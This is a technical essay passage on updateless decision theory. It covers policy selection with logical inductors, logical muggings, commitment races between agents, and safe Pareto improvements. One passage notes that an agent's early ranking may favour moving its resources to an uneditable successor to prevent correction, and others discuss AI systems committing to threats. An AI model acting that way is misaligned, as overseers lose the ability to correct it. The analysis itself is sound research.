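Suppose that by the early day the agent has a proof that crossing yields $0. Its early beliefs will then rank staying above crossing, so it will cross only when exploring, and when it does, the troll will blow up the bridge and crossing will yield $0. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if there is a proof that crossing yields $0, then crossing yields $0. By Löb's theorem, a theory like Peano arithmetic that proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" also proves S. The agent therefore proves that crossing yields $0 and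 stops crossing on ordinary days, even if its early beliefs originally favoured crossing.

A slower f only delays this. As long as f keeps growing, the early beliefs will eventually include the proof.

Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering the case where a trader with 90% of the initial weight wanted the agent to cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears, that trader would lose its influence at once. If prices only move quickly toward certainty, one step of the argument might fail.

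The agent also cannot change the policy it chose from its early beliefs as it thinks further about the problem. A clever policy might examine the alternatives and copy a better one, but an agent choosing from its early beliefs is not guaranteed to pick such a policy. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier choice, and doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

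In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski was more pessimistic. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, so an agent that spends time improving its early beliefs becomes less updateless. An agent with poor early beliefs could in principle choose a policy of deciding later, but it would have to know how poor its beliefs were, and a logical inductor isn't guaranteed to know this on an early day. Ideally, early beliefs would allow for everything the agent might later work out, so that the chosen policy responded well to all of it, but Demski knew of no beliefs like that.

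The 2019 post also argues that policy selection doesn't help several updateless agents coordinate. A policy chosen early can coordinate the early and late stages of one agent because they share a starting point, but two separate agents have no reason to share a starting point. Game theorists usually explain how players come to predict each other by supposing that they learn from repeated play, real or imagined, and an agent that chooses its policy from early beliefs has had little chance to learn. Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, but no longer thought the idea made sense for logical facts, and was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. One suggestion was to look for agents that learn to behave in the ways that made updatelessness attractive, instead of building it in through a fixed prior.

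## Why later reflection does not undo the choice

An agent that picks its policy from an early belief state goes on reasoning afterwards, and usually gets much better at it. We might expect it to notice a poor policy sooner or later and drop it. Unless its designer makes the early belief state advance, as policy selection does, it mostly won't. The argument has four steps:

1. The early belief state ranks the policies, and the agent follows the one at the top.
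2. When the agent learns a logical fact, the fact tells it which part of the policy applies. It does not change the ranking.
3. Changing the ranking, or the code that computes it, is something the agent does. Like any other act it belongs to a policy, so the early belief state ranks it too.
4. The agent therefore makes only the revisions that the early belief state would have welcomed, meaning those that belong to the top policy.

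In the mugging over the trillionth digit of pi, the agent is asked for $100 if the digit is even, and gets $1,000 if the digit is odd and it would have paid when asked. Its early belief state gives each case a probability of 1/2. Once the agent computes that the digit is even, it could save $100 by rewriting itself to act on its current beliefs. But a policy of rewriting itself and refusing if the digit is even leads to the same refusal as a policy of simply refusing, so both average $0 from the early point of view, while paying averages $450. The agent therefore leaves its code alone and pays.

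### How a fixed ranking responds to evidence

A fixed ranking can still favour a policy that responds to evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging with $10 and $100 at stake, in which Omega tosses a biased coin and every possible bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. How it should use them depends on how Omega determines what the agent would have done if the real toss had gone the other way.

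If Omega keeps the practice tosses as they were, the best policy uses them to estimate the bias. After n heads in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent should pay if this is below 10/11, so it pays after eight heads and refuses after ten. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to always pay, regardless of what they showed. The agent has the same prior in both games and never updates it, but in the first it acts exactly like an agent that has updated on the practice tosses.

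An updateless agent acts as if it had updated on an observation when what it does after that observation has almost no effect on its payoffs in other branches or on the chance of making the observation. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for computations, because it would limit the damage from an inductor's poor early beliefs. They don't yet know how to achieve this. In unpublished work, Eisenstat modified logical induction so that every change in the inductor's beliefs amounts to conditioning on something. If this works, it would supply the branches a policy needs to respond to logical facts.

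The argument fits poorly when the agent discovers that the early belief state miscalculated, and that its own early probabilities favour a different policy. Under policy selection, the early estimate stands despite the mistake. A designer could instead hold only the early probabilities fixed and let the agent redo the calculation with more computing power. Later reasoning would then undo the choice, but only by applying the early beliefs more accurately.

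### Rewriting the ranking

There is some mathematical support for the claim that the agent also uses its early belief state to judge changes to that state. Demski and colleagues say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. They compare each policy that includes self-modification with one that produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could solder new circuits into itself, or just act as if it had. If payoff depends only on outward behaviour, as they assume, the two policies are worth the same, so an updateless agent that ranks whole policies never strictly prefers to modify itself.

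The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption, and Demski and colleagues call it "not very satisfying". A single calculation picks the entire policy, so no earlier stage of the agent has to trust a later one that still has work to do. They also prove a more realistic version, for an agent that ranks its acts one at a time and does not know in advance what it will choose, but this requires much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must already know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

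Neither theorem covers an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. Demski's earlier work with Soto on that case did not produce one.

The assumption about outward behaviour may also fail for logical coins. In the example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, one inductor earns the prize only because Omega's edits miss the way its traders compute the digit. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change how it calculates. Its early beliefs would favour that change, so the four-step argument still holds, but the agent would no longer leave itself unchanged.

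A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives another reason why an early agent might interfere with a later one. A person could decide today whether to program an AI to do something, or leave the decision to the resulting superintelligence a thousand years later. The person's choice is probably correlated with the choices of other people, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. From the person's point of view, it could be bad to let the superintelligence base its decision on correlations that the person doesn't share. Demski answered that theorems of this kind always need assumptions, and that this one excludes differences in how an agent reaches a decision. The commenter doubted that the assumption usually holds in practice.

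An agent whose early belief state advances has a simpler reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it uses policy selection and gets the same offer about the same digit every week. If the digit is even, the agent eventually stops paying. Omega can foresee this, so if the digit is odd, the prizes stop at that point. While the early beliefs still assign a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even, each further week of paying is worth $450 on average, so freezing the early belief state is better under those beliefs than letting it advance. If the agent can edit its own code and its early beliefs are good enough for it to work this out, it will freeze them. A designer who relies on the advance to correct the agent therefore has to exclude freezing from the available policies.

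### An offerer who always asks

A good test of the argument is whether an agent can learn that it is being cheated. Suppose that an offerer repeats the logical mugging with a new digit of pi each time, at stakes of $100 and $1,000, and asks the agent to pay every time. The early belief state assigns probability e to the offerer having already computed the digits and chosen only even ones, on which the agent has to pay. If the offerer has not done this, the digits are as good as fair coin tosses. When the offerer works out what the agent would have done on a given digit, it holds the earlier digits fixed.

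Consider planning to pay at the jth request in a row. If the offerer is fair, there is a chance of 1/2^(j−1) that all the earlier digits were even, and the plan is then worth $450 on the next digit. If the offerer is cheating, the agent is sure to reach the jth request and lose $100. The plan therefore adds

(1 − e) × 450/2^(j−1) − 100e dollars

to the policy's average. This is above zero only while 2^j is less than 9(1 − e)/e.

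| Early probability of cheating (e) | 9(1 − e)/e | Requests the agent pays | Total paid to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 891 | 9 | $900 |
| 1/1,000 | 8,991 | 13 | $1,300 |
| 10^-6 | about 9 million | 23 | $2,300 |
| 10^-12 | about 9 trillion | 43 | $4,300 |
| 0 | no limit | all of them | no limit |

With e = 1/100, the agent pays nine times, because 2^9 is 512, and refuses the tenth request, because 2^10 is 1,024. It would do the same if it updated on all the earlier digits but not on the current one. After nine requests, the probability of cheating would be about 84%, and the probability that the next digit is even about 92%, just above 10/11.

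So an updateless agent can learn, but its early beliefs determine how fast. If e were a thousand times smaller, the agent would make about ten more payments before stopping. Other evidence, such as finding the offerer's list of digits it has checked, can end the payments sooner, provided that the early beliefs already connected such a list with cheating. If e is exactly zero, the agent will keep paying no matter how many requests it receives.

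Fresh digits matter here because the agent can learn from them about how the offerer chooses. If the offerer keeps using one digit, as in Demski's weekly offers, the agent learns nothing more after the first request. Even with e = 1/100, each week of paying adds $444.50 to the average, so the agent pays forever.

In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski and a reader consider a single offer about a statement that the agent can easily see is false. They agree that the agent shouldn't pay an Omega that searches for complicated false statements. The agent might pay an Omega that chose the same statement by a process equally likely to pick a true one. An early belief state must therefore include reasonable beliefs about the offerer's methods as well as about mathematics.

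The payments can also end if the agent doesn't rank policies by their average payoff. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagines an agent with $500 that Omega will approach five times about one coin toss, asking for $100 with a prize of $10,000 each time. The agent ranks policies by multiplying the money it would end up with after heads by the money it would end up with after tails, as in a bargaining problem between the two cases. Paying twice gives $300 × $20,500, or 6.15 million, and paying three times gives $200 × $30,500, or 6.1 million. So the agent stops after two payments, although it doesn't distrust Omega. But it still chooses this ranking at the start, and later discoveries can't change the ranking any more than they could change one based on average payoff.

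### Knowing a fact without acting on it

Yudkowsky claimed that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because learning something can't break its cooperation with the versions of itself that would have learned something else. He allowed one exception, an opponent who punishes the agent simply for having learned something, and such an opponent would have to give up some value of its own to do it.

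This fits the repeated mugging. An agent with e = 0 can compute every digit the offerer uses without losing anything. If its beliefs come from a logical inductor, it can also come to believe that the offerer is cheating.

Soto replied that the agent's early beliefs still determine which information its later acts may depend on. Letting an act depend on a piece of information helps an agent respond well in some situations but leaves it open to exploitation in others, and no rule can separate these cases for every possible set of beliefs. Based on its early beliefs, the agent may well choose a policy that acts on later information, but it can't then change its mind about which policy of that kind is best. The choice would be easy if the agent could foresee exactly when a digit would be useful, such as on a quiz show, because it could plan to use the digit only there, but agents can rarely foresee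 this.

Some readers suggested that the agent could learn everything first and decide afterwards which of it to use. Soto answered that if the later decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent is updateful again, and if it doesn't, the agent's early beliefs still determine the decision.

Yudkowsky seems right about what the agent may know, and Soto about how it may use that knowledge. The agent with e = 0 can know that it is dealing with a cheat and still pay, because its policy of paying came from beliefs in which cheating had no weight.

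Such zeros are a particular danger with logical inductors. An inductor's early belief state may give cheating no weight just because the inductor hasn't reached the sentence yet. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that a Bayesian can never move away from a probability of 0. An inductor can, and it corrects this zero as it runs, but an agent that keeps following the early ranking doesn't use the correction.

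Giving a possibility too much prior weight can be as hard to correct as giving it none. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If an agent starts with a 1/1,000 probability of being there and the reward is worth $1 million, refusing to pay Omega on Earth adds $1,000 to its policy's average payoff, while paying adds about $450. The agent therefore refuses, and keeps refusing no matter how much evidence it sees that it is on Earth.

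Evidence helped against the cheating offerer because a cheat and a fair offerer both make requests, and a long run of requests helps tell them apart. It doesn't help against the lizards, because their reward comes only in a world where the agent never sees Earth, and an updateless agent doesn't drop the worlds that its observations rule out.

A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since they might give a high probability to a God who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed that this matters but thought the problem is worse for updateless agents. Another reader pointed out that worlds that reward an act might be balanced by worlds that punish it. Demski conceded having overstated the case, but still expected that with a broad prior, such possibilities would in many situations influence an agent more than what it knows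 about its own world. This seems likely, since nothing ensures that the rewards and punishments cancel exactly.

### Handing control to a wiser successor

A policy of letting a later, wiser version of the agent decide can rank highly under an early belief state. Garrabrant worried that the early agent can't understand its successor well enough to direct it. Even so, the early agent may have good reason to trust its successor's judgement.

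Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* presents an imaginary critic who holds that an agent has to trust its own prior, because when it compares possible beliefs by how useful they would be, it always rates its own highest. Demski answers that this is true only of beliefs the agent can write out in detail. An agent that gives "the trillionth digit is even" probability one half can't name a better number, but it can still expect the probability it will have after computing the digit to be better.

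Logical inductors have a form of this trust. Garrabrant and colleagues show, roughly, that if an inductor learns it will later assign a sentence a probability above 0.7, its present probability for that sentence becomes at least about 0.7. So in a direct bet on a digit, the early ranking favours letting the later self choose.

In a mugging it doesn't. Suppose the repeated offer comes only once, with e = 1/100, and the later self can find out whether the offerer is cheating:

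| Instructions to the later self | Average from the early point of view |
|---|---|
| Do whatever your current beliefs favour | $0 |
| Pay without checking the offerer | $444.50 |
| Check the offerer, and pay if it is fair | $445.50 |

The early ranking lets the later self decide the question about the offerer, but not whether to act on the digit. Checking is worth 100e dollars, which is $1 here. If e is zero, checking is worth nothing, so any cost makes it rank below paying blindly. An early belief state therefore leaves a question to its successor only if it gives some weight to the mistake the successor would correct, and it is least likely to do so when the mistake is most serious.

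A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed an agent that does only this, spending a small fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then running it. Demski replied that an inductor stopped so early could pick a terrible successor.

Even putting plenty of weight on the right possibilities may not be enough. A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested an example with two envelopes, where opening one gains $100 and opening the other loses $10,000. A long computation reveals which is which. An updateless agent will do the computation and open the right envelope, or leave both closed if it has no time, so it apparently has no need to update.

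Demski replied with the example of an AI that starts with even odds on whether people value rainbows or puppies, and later finds out. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value them, and puppies, which are harder to make, are worth 90 if people value those. In a second version, whatever people turn out to value would have been worth just as much in the case that didn't happen.

| Policy | Average if only the actual case counts | Average if both cases count |
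|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual case counts, the AI learns what people value and acts on it, whereas if both cases count, it makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski admits that values that count both cases look like nonsense, but doesn't think a designer can easily keep them out of a broad prior. Such values might, for instance, apply to what happens inside mathematical computations, some of which are good models of the case that didn't happen.

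An agent acting on its early beliefs will therefore leave a question to a wiser successor when those beliefs give weight to the mistake the successor could fix and little in the cases that didn't happen depends on what the successor does. Most ordinary questions probably meet the second condition. Whether a question meets the first depends on what the early beliefs happened to include.

### Endorsed choices and irreversible acts

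Suppose one agent signed a contract before anyone computed the digit and left $100 with a bank, which pays Omega if the digit is even. An updateless agent made no such arrangement. If the digit is even, both pay. The agent with the contract may want its money back but be unable to get it. The updateless agent still holds its $100 and could refuse, but it pays because it follows a ranking that puts paying first. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Demski emphasises that the goal is to make such advance arrangements unnecessary.

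The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the agent. If an engineer replaces the early belief state with one that gives "even" a probability of 0.95, the updateless agent refuses at the next request. Changing the other agent's beliefs would not reverse its choice, because the bank has the money. The updateless agent's choice holds only while the ranking stays in place and the agent keeps consulting it.

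The acts that follow from an early ranking can still be irreversible. If an engineer corrects the agent with e = 1/100 after its sixth payment, the agent avoids the remaining $300 in payments but can't recover the $600 it has already paid. The early ranking may also favour an act that prevents correction, such as moving the agent's resources to a successor that nobody can edit. Improving the early beliefs later may then have no effect. Threats and promises to rivals can have the same result, because the rivals act on them before anyone can withdraw them.

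### Whether the agent has made an error

The agent that endlessly pays a cheat has made no error by its own standard. It chose the policy that its early beliefs ranked highest and then followed it. It doesn't judge the policy by its current beliefs, so it can agree that it is losing money and still deny that it chose badly.

This defence works well for muggings over fair digits. *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that the gains from paying go to versions of the agent that it no longer believes in, and that the claim that paying does better on average "depends entirely on one's prior". The updateless agent and its updateful critic agree on all the facts and differ only on which beliefs should judge the choice. In Agent Simulates Predictor, by contrast, the agent that follows its early policy receives the $1,000,000, so its later beliefs give it little reason to object to that policy.

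Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* offers a way to tell a bad decision rule from bad beliefs. It calls a decision problem calibrated if the agent's expectations match what actually happens in the problem. A poor result counts against the rule only if the problem is calibrated, since otherwise the agent was misinformed about its situation. According to the essay, a real drawback of updateless decision theory is that it needs a prior, which decision problems don't supply.

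We can check calibration for logical coins over a series of digits. An agent that assigns each new digit a one-half probability of being even is calibrated if the offerer is fair, because about half the digits will be even. If the offerer picks only even digits, the agent is badly miscalibrated. We can then reasonably call this an error, but it is in the agent's early weights, not in the rule of keeping to them.

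*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism* says that unless priors capture something about reality, they "are just mistaken beliefs", and that an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never discover the mistake. An updateless agent can't rely on the usual reassurance that reasonable priors tend to agree after enough evidence, because it doesn't wait for that agreement before choosing.

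An agent can also be unsure which prior it ought to have. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski suggests that people are still working out which beliefs they endorse, and so have reason to update on that question even if they are updateless about others. *Open-minded updatelessness* would let an agent adopt a new prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. An agent that allows for such doubts at the start can later decide that its first ranking was a mistake and act on that judgement. The agent with e = 0 allowed for no such doubts, so it can calculate exactly how much it has given a cheat and still pay again.

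## Commitments made before other agents are understood

The cheat in the repeated mugging could choose which digits of pi to use but couldn't change them. Rival agents are harder to deal with, because their actions may depend on the policy they expect to face. If two agents choose their policies before understanding each other, they can do each other great harm, even if their early beliefs seem reasonable.

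### A rival's program as a logical fact

An agent can learn only by observation which program a rival runs, what inputs the program receives, and whether it draws random numbers from a physical source. Given these empirical facts, the rival's choice is a logical fact, settled by computation alone like the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that has the rival's source code can learn this fact by running the code or by proving something about it. It can also get weaker evidence by noticing that programs of a similar design tend to back down. Soto points out that an agent learns something about a rival's strategy from even a little thought about the rival's incentives, so it can hardly think about a game without learning about its opponent.

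A digit of pi stays the same whether or not an agent commits to paying Omega. But a rival's program may calculate what the agent will do and respond to the result, so what the agent wants to learn about the rival can depend on the policy it is choosing. The agent can't always learn this by simulating the rival. If each program starts by running the other to the end, neither finishes, so at least one has to act on an incomplete understanding of the other.

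### Two agents who each expect the other to yield

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or dare.

| | Rival yields | Rival dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3 each | 1 for the agent, 4 for the rival |
| Agent dares | 4 for the agent, 1 for the rival | −10 each |

An updateful agent works out what the rival will do and picks its best response. If the rival will dare, the agent yields, since 1 is better than −10. A rival that foresees this will dare and collect 4, so the agent can expect only 1. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent would do better if it couldn't calculate the rival's move.

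The agent could instead commit to daring before it has worked the rival out, in the hope that the rival will notice and yield. If p is the probability that the rival yields, committing is worth

4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10,

which is more than 1 when p is above 11/14, or about 0.79.

Suppose two agents each start with a probability of 0.8 that the other will yield. Each expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 from committing, so both commit, and both get −10. If both had started with 0.7, each would have expected −0.2 from committing, and both would have waited.

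The order in which a designer lists traders can make this difference. Suppose only two traders bet on "the rival will yield", one buying (0.9 − price) shares a day and the other (0.6 − price). The trader listed first has a weight of 1/2 and the second has 1/4. Ignoring their budgets, the price clears at 0.8 if the optimistic trader comes first and at 0.7 if it comes second. One agent commits and the other waits, although they use the same theory and theorems.

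The threshold also depends on what the agent expects if it waits. Waiting is worth 1 if every rival will take advantage of a waiting agent. If the agent instead thinks its rival will yield with probability p whether or not it commits, waiting and yielding is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Committing is then better only when p is above 11/12, so an agent with p = 0.8 does not commit. A worse crash also raises the threshold. If both sides lost 100 instead of 10, an agent expecting 1 from waiting would need p above 101/104, about 0.97. That keeps agents with moderate early beliefs from committing, but an inductor's early price can easily be 0.98 for no good reason.

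### Racing to decide first

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes the general pattern for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, so each wants to commit as early as possible. They would all do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

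Each agent learns about the others in its own order and adapts to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent can therefore be "first" even if it commits a thousand years after its rival, as long as the rival has foreseen its commitment and it has not foreseen the rival's. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, which makes logical updatelessness an especially dangerous form of the race.

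Demski describes the same race from the updateless agent's side. The agent wants the option of moving first in every game, so that everyone else has to react to its rules. It also wants to understand how they will react. When two such agents meet, each tries to settle how it will decide before the other does, so they compete to make the less informed decision. Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one act, and the race leaves less time to do it.

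Suppose that, under policy selection, one agent chooses its policy using its beliefs from day 1,000 and its rival uses beliefs from day 100. By day 1,000 the first agent may have worked out that the rival has committed to daring, so its best policy is to yield. Its designer would have done better to choose day 50, but the rival's designer could then reply with day 20. An inductor is not guaranteed to have sensible beliefs about other agents that early.

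Kokotajlo is unsure how serious the problem is, and considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself simply by altering its code, and that others could verify this more easily than they could a person's commitment. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also notes that agents able to read each other's code may find aggressive commitments more attractive because they are more credible. The same ability lets agents verify cooperative commitments.

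### What a committed agent can still learn

An agent that has committed to dare can still study its rival. It can run the rival's program, find that the rival has also committed, and become certain that they will crash. It can act on this knowledge wherever its policy allows, for example by moving its valuables out of the car. But it can't use the knowledge to yield, so it crashes knowingly, like the agent that keeps paying someone it knows is cheating.

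The obvious remedy is a better policy, such as "dare, unless the rival has already committed to daring". If 80% of rivals would yield and 20% have committed, this averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, which is far better than 1.2. The trouble is that rivals may foresee the exception and commit in order to exploit it. If a fraction r of the rivals who would have yielded do this, the average is

0.8 × (4(1 − r) + r) + 0.2 = 3.4 − 2.4r.

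The exception is still worth having unless r is above 11/12. If every rival exploits it, the agent gets 1, which is what it expected from waiting. So an agent should drop the exception only if it is nearly sure that its rivals will both foresee it and react to it. Two agents that both include the exception also have to settle which of them backs down.

The relevant early beliefs are about how other programs respond to one's own, which is probably the hardest part of mathematics for an early inductor to get right. There may also be more than one belief about this that would come true if held, as with self-fulfilling prices.

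### Policies that clash although the beliefs would have agreed

Two agents can choose incompatible policies because they started with different logical priors, even on a question that further computation would settle. Suppose a long simulation would show which of two agents, A and B, would win a fight, and both expect the weaker one to yield once the result is known. Before running it, A assigns probability 0.8 to "A is stronger", and B assigns it 0.2. Each therefore thinks the other will yield with probability 0.8, and each commits to not yielding.

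Later both agents finish the simulation and find that A is stronger. Any two logical inductors eventually agree about a result like this. If the agents had waited, A would have dared and B would have yielded, for payoffs of 4 and 1. Instead both get −10, even though they now agree. If the question were an independent sentence, they could disagree forever.

As Demski argued about policy selection, separate agents have no reason to share the same starting beliefs. People mostly agree because they have lived in the same world for a long time and learned a lot about it. An agent that goes back to its early beliefs discards much of the experience that would have led it to agree with others.

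Agents can also clash over what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other sets the limit by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

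For example, suppose that A and B have to divide 90 plots of land. A gains 1 point per plot. B gains 2 points per plot but can use only 45, so either could gain at most 90 points.

| Rule | Plots for A | Plots for B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

If A believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B in the Nash rule, A demands 60 of the 90 plots and B demands 45, for a total of 105. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and has committed to punishing it. Neither made an arithmetic mistake, and more computation would not tell them which rule to use.

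### Reasons to expect fewer crashes

A commitment affects a rival only if the rival can predict it, and prediction may take too much computation. If the rival can't predict the agent, its choice doesn't depend on the agent's policy. An agent that gives the rival a 0.8 chance of yielding then expects 1.2 from daring and 2.6 from yielding, so it has no motive to race to commit. Agents can also make themselves hard to simulate, for instance by letting physical randomness decide which of many long calculations to run. But an agent that wants rivals to see its commitment can instead adopt a very short program that always dares.

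*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent agents need not hurry, because they can simply decide not to simulate each other until they have thought carefully and committed. They would know that others were doing the same, and so would make moderate demands with mild penalties. In the post's example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The final share s of each satisfies

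s = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − s),

so s is 47. With the same rules, two agents that each demanded 60% would end up with 20%, and at two thirds nothing would be left. Small overlaps are therefore cheap, but the scheme relies on the two sides' guesses about each other being close.

A few days later the author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw. An agent could promise to yield to anyone who committed to an ultimatum without having foreseen that promise. The promise gives no one who foresees it a reason to commit, so it seems harmless. But if agents commonly make it, blindly committing to a harsh ultimatum becomes advantageous, and the race starts again. The author still thought mild penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. That seems right, and it is a much more modest claim than the title's.

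Yudkowsky replies to Kokotajlo that sensible agents make early commitments unprofitable. If someone demands $6 of a $10 prize and you think $5 is fair, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, however early the other side committed to it. In the land example, B accepts A's demand for 60 plots three times in four, so A averages 45 plots and gains nothing by asking for 60. This is much better than certain war, but the deal still fails a quarter of the time. Soto objects that a view of what is fair is itself an early belief, which a rival need not share.

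Agents may nevertheless come to share such views. Kokotajlo has since suggested that they could learn norms from history, in which people from different cultures have often had to find terms that both sides could accept. Agents that expect many rivals to resist bullying also have less reason to race to commit. Soto adds that agents may notice that most lines of thought are safe, and so feel no need to commit before thinking. Only a few topics would then be dangerous, and proposals to update selectively try to exploit that.

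Yet Soto puts the chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily at below one half. Greater intelligence helps an agent with a fixed task, such as beating a human at Go, but it does not help in the same way against a copy of itself. As agents get better at cooperating, they also get better at finding ways to take a slightly larger share. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and the answer may depend on what the agents believe when they first consider the question.

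Agents could also use a shared rule to rank joint policies, which specify what everyone does. In Chicken, a rule that maximises the total payoff would choose "both yield" (6) over "one dares" (5). Each agent could then adopt the policy of yielding to any rival whose program plays its part and daring against all others. A rival has good reason to play its part, since it gets 3 by doing so and at most 1 otherwise. But as the land example shows, reasonable rules can disagree, and the agents then face the same problem in choosing a rule.

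### Making the crash harmless

One approach avoids the question of who should yield. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to a game that are sure to leave nobody worse off and somebody better off, even though nobody can predict how the players would have played the original game. They call these changes safe Pareto improvements.

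In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both will have one, and if both demand the desert they fight a war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, and reward them as if conflicting demands without armies were as bad as a war.

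| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Representatives' rewards without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same rewards as before, so they should make the same demands. Where the result would have been war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. In the only equilibrium that treats both sides alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the change raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know this or agree on any probabilities.

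An ordinary compromise is harder to agree on than a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose the two agents in the Chicken game could sign a binding deal to yield, worth 3 to each. Agents that give each other a 0.8 chance of yielding would sign, because they expect only 1.2 from daring. The race hurts these agents because they commit before they can talk. Agents that give each other a 0.95 chance of yielding expect 3.3 from daring and would refuse the deal, although they can't both be right. They could still accept a safe Pareto improvement, since neither would have to give up the victory it expects.

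*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works this out for a version of Chicken in which each player loses 9 in a crash, a player who dares alone gets 5 while the other gets 1, and both get 3 if both yield. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. A rational player would never concede, since yielding is always better. Before playing, the players agree to treat their choices of "dare" or "yield" only as tokens that determine what they really do and who pays whom.

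| Tokens | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player's token is "dare", the second player concedes and the first transfers 3 of the 8 to the second, leaving 5 and 3. If both tokens are "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both yield, for an average payoff of −2. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Halving all of a player's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which choice is best, so in both games daring is better than yielding exactly when the other player yields with probability above 5/6.

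In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments on randomly generated games, payments of this kind made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and substantially larger. If the players can also sell an outside party a contract that depends on the tokens, an improvement exists in essentially every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

### What both sides have to believe

Agents can make safe Pareto improvements without sharing a logical prior, but they need some common ground. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Each country must also believe that the other's instructions bind its representative. Each country's instructions apply only if the other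 gives matching ones, since otherwise a country could send its army against an undefended rival.

The second assumption is the most doubtful for agents that know why they are playing the new game. If a representative cared about the real payoffs, it would lose nothing in a clash without armies, so it would demand the desert every time. A rival that expects this has no reason to sign. The agreement works only if both sides believe that making the clash harmless won't make anyone more aggressive, including when they set the demands they bring to the agreement.

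These beliefs are largely about how programs behave, so they too concern logical facts that an early belief state may get wrong. They are easier for an early inductor to form than predictions about who will yield, because two games can have similarities that are easy to check even when nobody can solve either game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the same idea to help an outsider choose which game two other people should play, without predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

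Agents can also build the improvement into their own programs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each program first computes what its default policy would do. If the defaults would lead to a bad outcome and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace that outcome with one that is better for both. Two agents committed to daring could then avoid crashing into each other while keeping their commitments against everyone else, if they had included the renegotiation step before committing.

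There may be several possible improvements, and the two sides can disagree about which to adopt, so a smaller version of the race can return. The larger danger is that an agent commits unconditionally before it has thought of any of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on the subject in April 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. As part of that work, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test current models for choices and reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later.

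## Updating on some logical facts and not others

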